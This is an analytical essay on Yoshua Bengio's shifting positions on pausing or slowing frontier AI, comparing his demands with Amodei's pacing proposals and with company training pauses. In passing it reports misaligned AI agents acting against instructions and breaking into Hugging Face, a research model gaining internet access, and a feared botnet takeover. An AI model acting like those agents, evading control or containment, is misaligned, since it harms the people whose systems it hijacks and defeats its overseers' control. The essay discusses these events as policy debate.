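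Concentrated power was already one of his reasons for signing the pause letter in 2023. Only its ranking among his concerns is new, and that may not have lasted. After the Hugging Face breach, he began his September 2026 speech to the Security Council with AI agents acting against instructions, and he did not rank the three threats he named. The summary printed above AFP's interview with him that month describes autonomous agents as the central threat, but the wording is the newspaper's, so it is weak evidence that he had changed his mind again.

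### Even a 1% chance

Bengio's last reason is that nobody knows which approach will work. He finds even a 1% chance of catastrophe unacceptable, so he thinks it would be foolish to rely entirely on patching current systems. He also suspects that groupthink makes the companies too optimistic about controlling AI. The same bias could affect LawZero, which is another reason to fund several teams with different ideas.

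Wiblin sketched how people who work on the patches might defend them. They may think the world faces a 50% risk of disaster, which fixing the worst mistakes could cut to 10%. If Scientist AI had a 30% chance of working in the cases where the patches fail, it would cut the risk from 10% to 7%. That would be a bargain for a budget as small as LawZero's, even though Scientist AI would probably fail.

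But 7% is still seven times the 1% risk that Bengio calls unacceptable. If he means that figure literally, trying more approaches is not enough, and developers should stop until the risk is below 1%. His other statements are similarly strict. At Davos he cited a poll in which, he said, 40% of machine-learning researchers saw a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes, and he rejected such a gamble outright. In October 2026 he wrote that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable", a standard that no powerful technology could meet.

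The argument gives him a reason to try Scientist AI as well, but not to give up on a pause. It also supports the pause letter's demand that developers build powerful AI only once they are confident it is safe.

### Explanations he does not give

All four reasons either go back to 2023 or are compatible with a pause, so there may be other explanations for the change. Bengio's official roles, his need for money and the political climate could each have influenced what he asked for. He has not said that any of them did, so what follows is inference from dates and circumstances.

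Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which gives no policy advice, and co-chairs a United Nations scientific panel that cannot make rules. A chair who campaigned for a halt might find it harder to persuade governments that the science was neutral. When the report's second edition came out in February 2026, he told Transformer that the ball was "in policymakers' hands", which is consistent with his role as chair.

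The dates count against this explanation, because he became chair in November 2023, two months after he had left the pause out of his statement for the Future of Life Institute. He has also continued to advocate for policies as chair, backing California's AI bill, signing a call for red lines and asking the Security Council for compulsory licences. At most, the role may have made him more careful to separate his own opinions from the report's findings.

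Money is a more plausible influence. In April 2026 Bengio hoped to raise hundreds of millions of dollars for LawZero with government support. Governments that want economic growth from AI give him a reason not to sound opposed to the technology. An AI design is also much easier to fund than a pause. He wrote "We need to slow down" three weeks after Canada and Germany announced their commitment on 16 September.

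The Hugging Face breach and that summer's other incidents are a simpler explanation for the timing than the idea that he waited for the money. He still had donors to worry about, since he wrote in that October letter that LawZero had a plan to secure "billions more". One of LawZero's funders, the Future of Life Institute, would be very unlikely to object if he asked for another pause. There is good evidence that he needed government money, but no evidence that it changed what he said.

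Bengio has commented on how much the political climate has changed. In September 2023 he praised governments for their "great openness to dialogue". In January 2026, when a World Economic Forum interviewer asked whether he saw political will for international cooperation, he answered "very little right now", because most governments underestimated how powerful AI could become. By September 2026 he thought governments might be near a turning point, according to The News International's *AI regulation could be nearing dramatic shift* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic had just called for a slowdown in advanced AI, and OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk had expressed support.

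Governments still disagreed at the Security Council that month. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that Britain would seek a single set of global standards when it takes over the G20 presidency next year. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*).

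A hostile climate could explain why Bengio talked more about a technical solution in early 2026 and more about slowing down that autumn. It cannot explain why he stopped mentioning the pause in September 2023, when he found governments receptive. Their receptiveness is the more likely reason. Governments had started to listen while the companies had ignored the letter, so laws and treaties may have looked like a better use of his time than another appeal to the companies. He also did not ask for less when the climate worsened. In the Davos interview where he saw little political will, he said that international coordination was "the only way" to manage the catastrophic risks.

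## Does he still want AI development slowed or stopped?

Bengio wants frontier AI development to slow down. He also wants to forbid developers from training any system that could do large-scale harm until they have shown independent experts that it is safe to train. He has not asked for another fixed-length pause. In October 2025 he signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. A year later, when the heads of AI companies had begun to favour a slower pace, he said they could slow down if they wanted to and asked the companies' safety-minded employees to leave.

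### The call to prohibit superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter, launched the new call on 22 October 2025, the date of Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is a single sentence. It asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to stay in force until two conditions hold:

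- There is a broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably".
- There is "strong public buy-in".

The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), names Bengio and Hinton among the first to sign, along with Stuart Russell, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The number of signatures has since passed 71,000.

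How much the statement would forbid depends on what "development" means. If it means only the final step, no company would have had to stop anything in October 2025, because none was that close. But several companies openly aim to build superintelligence, so a stricter reading could cover most of their research. The institute also defines superintelligence in two ways. The statement's preamble describes AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release uses "most". An AI that beat everyone at 70% of such tasks would meet only the looser definition. Developers can't know exactly how capable a model will be before they train it, so a workable ban would have to stop them somewhere below the forbidden level, but the statement doesn't specify where.

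Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. In the press release, Bengio discussed how to "safely advance toward superintelligence". He thinks scientists must first work out how to design systems that are incapable of harming people, and that the public needs a much stronger say. Yuval Noah Harari, who also signed, called superintelligence "completely unnecessary". Harari would presumably be content if nobody ever met the two conditions, whereas Bengio is trying to meet the scientific one himself.

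Alongside the statement, the institute published a poll of Americans in which 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, went further and said that 95% "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have reached this figure by counting everyone except the 5% who supported the current lack of regulation, but a person can want AI regulated and still want their own country to win the race.

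Hinton did not sign the 2023 pause letter, and he told Reuters that May that a pause in research was unrealistic. He has since signed the superintelligence statement, which calls for a prohibition with conditions. Bengio signed both the pause letter and the statement. Both men also signed the scientists' letter of October 2026 on containing AI models.

### What he asked for in 2026

In April 2026, Bengio told Wiblin that companies should not let untrusted AI design its successors. He didn't mention speed, but following this advice would slow the whole field. That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay that made slowing down a respectable position among AI executives. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mostly because AI was getting better at building AI.

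Bengio doubts that current tests can show whether an AI is honest, so he is in effect asking for that one activity to stop until there is better evidence.

By mid-September he was asking for time more generally. "Society needs time to put in place what needs to be put in place," he said in RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). That week he told The Guardian that he was more optimistic than many observers because he could see public opinion shifting. He compared the moment to the start of the pandemic, when governments acted quickly once they realised the danger.

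The News International, reporting the Guardian interview second-hand, mentioned Amodei's call for a slowdown and then wrote that Bengio "rejected that argument", saying a slowdown would "cost them financially". He was more likely rejecting the suspicion that the companies' warnings were a publicity stunt, since a stunt that cost them money would make little sense. The literal reading, that he opposed a slowdown, would be very odd in the week he told AFP that society needed time. A week later, he addressed the suspicion of a stunt at the UN Security Council and said that the dangers were real.

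In that speech, Bengio said of the companies, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." In his open letter of 8 October to their employees, he called the recent loss of control over AI agents concerning and, shortly afterwards, wrote, "We need to slow down." He had also become more pessimistic about governments. Three weeks after comparing the moment to the pandemic, he did not believe that sufficient regulation was on track to arrive in time. This may be why he turned to employees, who can act without waiting for a law.

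Bengio argues that safety work inside AI companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with getting the next model ready for release. He quotes Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic a few weeks earlier and described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" there. Coxon's colleagues had accepted that the race was happening and were trying to make their own part of it as safe as possible.

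It is far from clear that resignations would slow AI development. Bengio concedes that insiders have much more information and many more resources than the public. If the most careful people leave, the rest may train the next model just as fast, with fewer colleagues to object. Amodei wants careful people to exert influence by joining a company instead of leaving one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices led them to choose Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This works only while careful people are willing to join some frontier company.

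A few departures would probably change little at a company with thousands of staff, though losing most of a security team could delay a model for months. Bengio also has a stake in the answer. He told the employees that LawZero and groups like it lack "time, and people like you".

### The companies slow down on their own terms

In July 2026, workers at leading AI companies called for a slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and other AI leaders said they supported pacing the technology's advance, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*.

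Amodei's September essay turned "pacing" into a plan. Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Pacing means giving developers time to make their models safe and outsiders time to confirm it, but Amodei wrote that it "does not mean halting model training".

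Besides the acceleration, he was worried about the agents that had broken into Hugging Face. He thought that in 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Two companies have stopped or delayed some of their work since August:

- OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning on 18 August, Axios reported.
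- OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company described this in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).
- Anthropic put off pretraining its next model until at least January, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported on 30 November.

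Responding to the two chief executives in October, Bengio wrote that Altman and Amodei had given the Security Council speeches "very similar to mine", but that their actions were "not the actions of leaders who truly believe they have a choice". He accused the companies of giving safety research a lower priority while pushing relentlessly towards AI that improves itself. He does not appear to have commented publicly on OpenAI's pauses in particular or, so far, on Anthropic's delay, which Anthropic announced six days after his CBS News interview came out.

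The pauses support his claim that the companies can slow down. On the day he said "They can", OpenAI had already stopped training its most capable models, and it did not drop out of the race. But the pauses don't show that a company could stop for long and stay competitive. Anthropic's delay lasts at least six weeks, about a quarter of the time the pause letter requested. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage saying that the company wanted the time mainly to improve its models' alignment and the security of their weights, and that no incident prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

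Responding to Amodei, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes scenarios of AI development, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The two judgements are compatible because six weeks is a lot to lose to a rival, but the world gains little time if rivals keep going and Anthropic continues its smaller experiments.

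In another respect, Amodei has moved towards Bengio. In his November essay, he proposes a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds its own successors without people. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Bengio had asked for a stricter rule in April, with the wait ending only when developers could trust the AI, however long that took.

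Bengio and Amodei still disagree about stopping. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. Bengio rejects the argument about a race, saying that neither the United States nor China is prepared to build AI safely. Their dispute depends on control, because a lead over China might matter enormously if Anthropic could control superintelligence, but is worth nothing if whoever builds it first would probably lose control of it.

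Amodei also thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents or deceive people much, so studying alignment in them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He has a point about alignment research. But the pause proposed in the letter was also meant to provide time to set up audits, regulators and the tracking of computing power. None of that required better models, and it would have been useful when the agents broke into Hugging Face.

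His argument supports pausing now more strongly than he admits. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, researchers would have plenty to study during a pause in training more powerful models.

### Three demands compared

The table compares the pause letter and the superintelligence statement, both of which Bengio signed, with his own speech to the Security Council.

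| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Security Council speech, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would stop | Training of more powerful systems | Development of superintelligence | Development of AI that could cause large-scale harm; training or deployment without proof of safety |
| Above what threshold | "More powerful than GPT-4", undefined | Better than all humans at "most" or "essentially all" cognitive tasks | Able to cause large-scale harm; no measure given |
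| For how long | At least six months | No set time | No set time |
| Who must act | AI labs, or governments if the labs refuse | Not stated | Developers, under rules agreed by all countries |
| What ends the halt | The six months pass, but developers should still be confident of safety before building powerful systems | Scientific consensus and public support | Independent experts accept the proof for a particular system |
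| How it is enforced | Publicly and verifiably, by no stated method; a government moratorium as a fallback | Not stated | Licences, liability insurance and incident reports; no authority named |

The letter's threshold went out of date as soon as companies passed GPT-4. A threshold based on harm would not go out of date, but someone would have to judge in advance what a model could do. A company could not use any of the three texts to determine whether it may start a training run.

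Of the three proposals, only the one in the speech would restrict particular companies without waiting for superintelligence and with no end date. It is also the only one not called a pause, a moratorium or a prohibition.

### Is a demand for proof a halt under another name?

The argument that it is has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody may train a frontier system without first showing independent experts that it is safe to train.
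2. No developer can show this today.
3. So nobody may train a frontier system today.

The first premise is Bengio's proposal, and he comes close to asserting the second when he complains that the companies have no convincing technical solutions. If both premises are true, he is in effect asking for a stop that could last much longer than six months.

A conditional halt would still work differently from a timed one. Suppose company A spends heavily on safety and satisfies the experts after eight months, while company B spends nothing. Under a six-month pause, both resume training on the same day, whatever they have learned. Under Bengio's rule, A resumes after eight months and B stays stopped, which gives B a reason to copy A's safety work. The rule also gives B a reason to lobby for more lenient experts, an incentive that a fixed date would not create.

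The argument could fail at several points, one of which is the difference between training a system and deploying it. A developer might be unable to prove that a model is safe to release, yet make a good case that it is safe to train in a sealed building with no internet connection and strict limits on who can use it. OpenAI says its frontier training now runs without live internet access. The experts would still have to consider whether the model could be stolen or could manipulate the staff, but they might be satisfied. Training would then continue while releases stopped, and companies could keep gaining capabilities in private, which Bengio considers especially dangerous.

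How long the halt would last also depends on how strong the proof must be. Suppose the experts put a training run's chance of causing a catastrophe at 1 in 2,000. The run would pass if the limit were 1 in 1,000 and fail if it were 1 in 10,000. Bengio didn't give a limit in the speech. Taken literally, his October remark that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable would make the halt permanent, because even Scientist AI would fail, as its theorem doesn't reduce the risk to zero. He plainly doesn't want a permanent halt, since he told the Council he was confident that people can create AI that "demonstrably remains under our control". So he must accept some small risk, and until he says how small, nobody can tell how long his rule would stop the companies.

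A developer could also escape the rule by showing that its system is too weak to do large-scale harm. This would be easy to show for a program that reads X-rays, so the halt would not cover most of the AI industry. It would get harder each year for general-purpose models as they became more capable.

The halt would also be only partial if some countries rejected the rule, because training would continue there and some companies would move.

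Finally, somebody might supply the proof, which would end the halt as Bengio intends. He is working on a method that could do this, Scientist AI, but that puts him in an awkward position. If it were the first design to pass, he would have argued for the rule that kept every other design out. LawZero has no shareholders who would profit, but the experts who judge the proof should be as independent of it as they are of the companies.

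### People who want more than a slowdown

David Krueger, an AI researcher in Montreal, was once Bengio's student and introduced him to some of the arguments about loss of control. Krueger now wants more than a slowdown. *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports a warning that extinction is "just a matter of time" if the slowdown doesn't go far enough.

The AI Futures Project sets out a similar view in more detail. It wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. The two countries would then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. The group thinks a slowdown in one country cannot be enough, because making the risk very small will take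 many years, far longer than any American lead.

Bengio agrees that the answer has to be international, but he hasn't asked one country to stop first. In his October letter he recalled the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic weapons under international control, which failed because of "a race that neither side would step out of first". The United States intended to keep its bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union would not accept this. The AI Futures Project's plan is an attempt to avoid that failure. A country that had already stopped its own training runs would be making a more credible offer but taking a larger risk, so the plan includes a way to start again.

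Someone who wants a full stop could also object that Scientist AI, as research on a safer superintelligence, feeds the race. If Bengio's design turns out to be more capable than today's models, as he thinks it might, publishing it would give every company a better way to build powerful AI, and a reckless company could use the method without the guardrail. His optimism may also do harm, because a minister who hears from the world's most cited scientist that controllable AI is achievable has one more reason not to stop development.

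The companies were racing long before LawZero existed and spend far more than it does, so its research has probably not sped them up much so far. A halt also needs some way to end. Governments would be more willing to sign a treaty that stopped training until a known method was ready than an indefinite one. The objection would become serious if LawZero found that its Predictor outperformed ordinary models. LawZero would then have to decide whether to share the training method before any rule required the guardrail, and the safety theorem does not help with that decision.

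### People who see no catastrophe to prevent

LeCun, who now has his own company, AMI Labs, rejects the argument that AI development should stop because it could cause human extinction. He has "zero concerns" about that risk and considers Amodei "deluded" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). If he is right, a halt would delay the benefits of AI without making extinction any less likely.

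That delay could lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. Amodei, who thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of a little over 8 billion. Suppose, very generously, that AI would otherwise have prevented all those deaths. By a rough calculation, a one-year delay would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to lower it by more than about 7 points.

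The calculation counts only people alive today, whose interests Bengio stressed in 2023. By this measure, a delay of a year or two looks worthwhile to anyone who takes his fears even moderately seriously. A halt with no end date is much harder to justify, unless the danger is very large or people keep getting most of AI's benefits in the meantime. The superintelligence statement's supporters expect narrower AI tools to provide most of those benefits in fields such as health and energy. If the chance of extinction is zero, as LeCun more or less believes, the calculation doesn't justify any delay.

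But Bengio's rule doesn't depend on extinction. He told AFP that the destruction of humanity was "an extreme", and that it would still be "very, very serious" if AI shut down a banking system. To reject the rule entirely, LeCun would have to show that such attacks are also unlikely, or that ordinary engineering can prevent them. His view that the recent incidents were engineering failures points to the second answer, which is reasonable. Better containment would be much easier than proof before training and might have stopped the agents that reached Hugging Face. But it would have to keep working as the agents became more capable, and the developers responsible for containing them had failed that summer.
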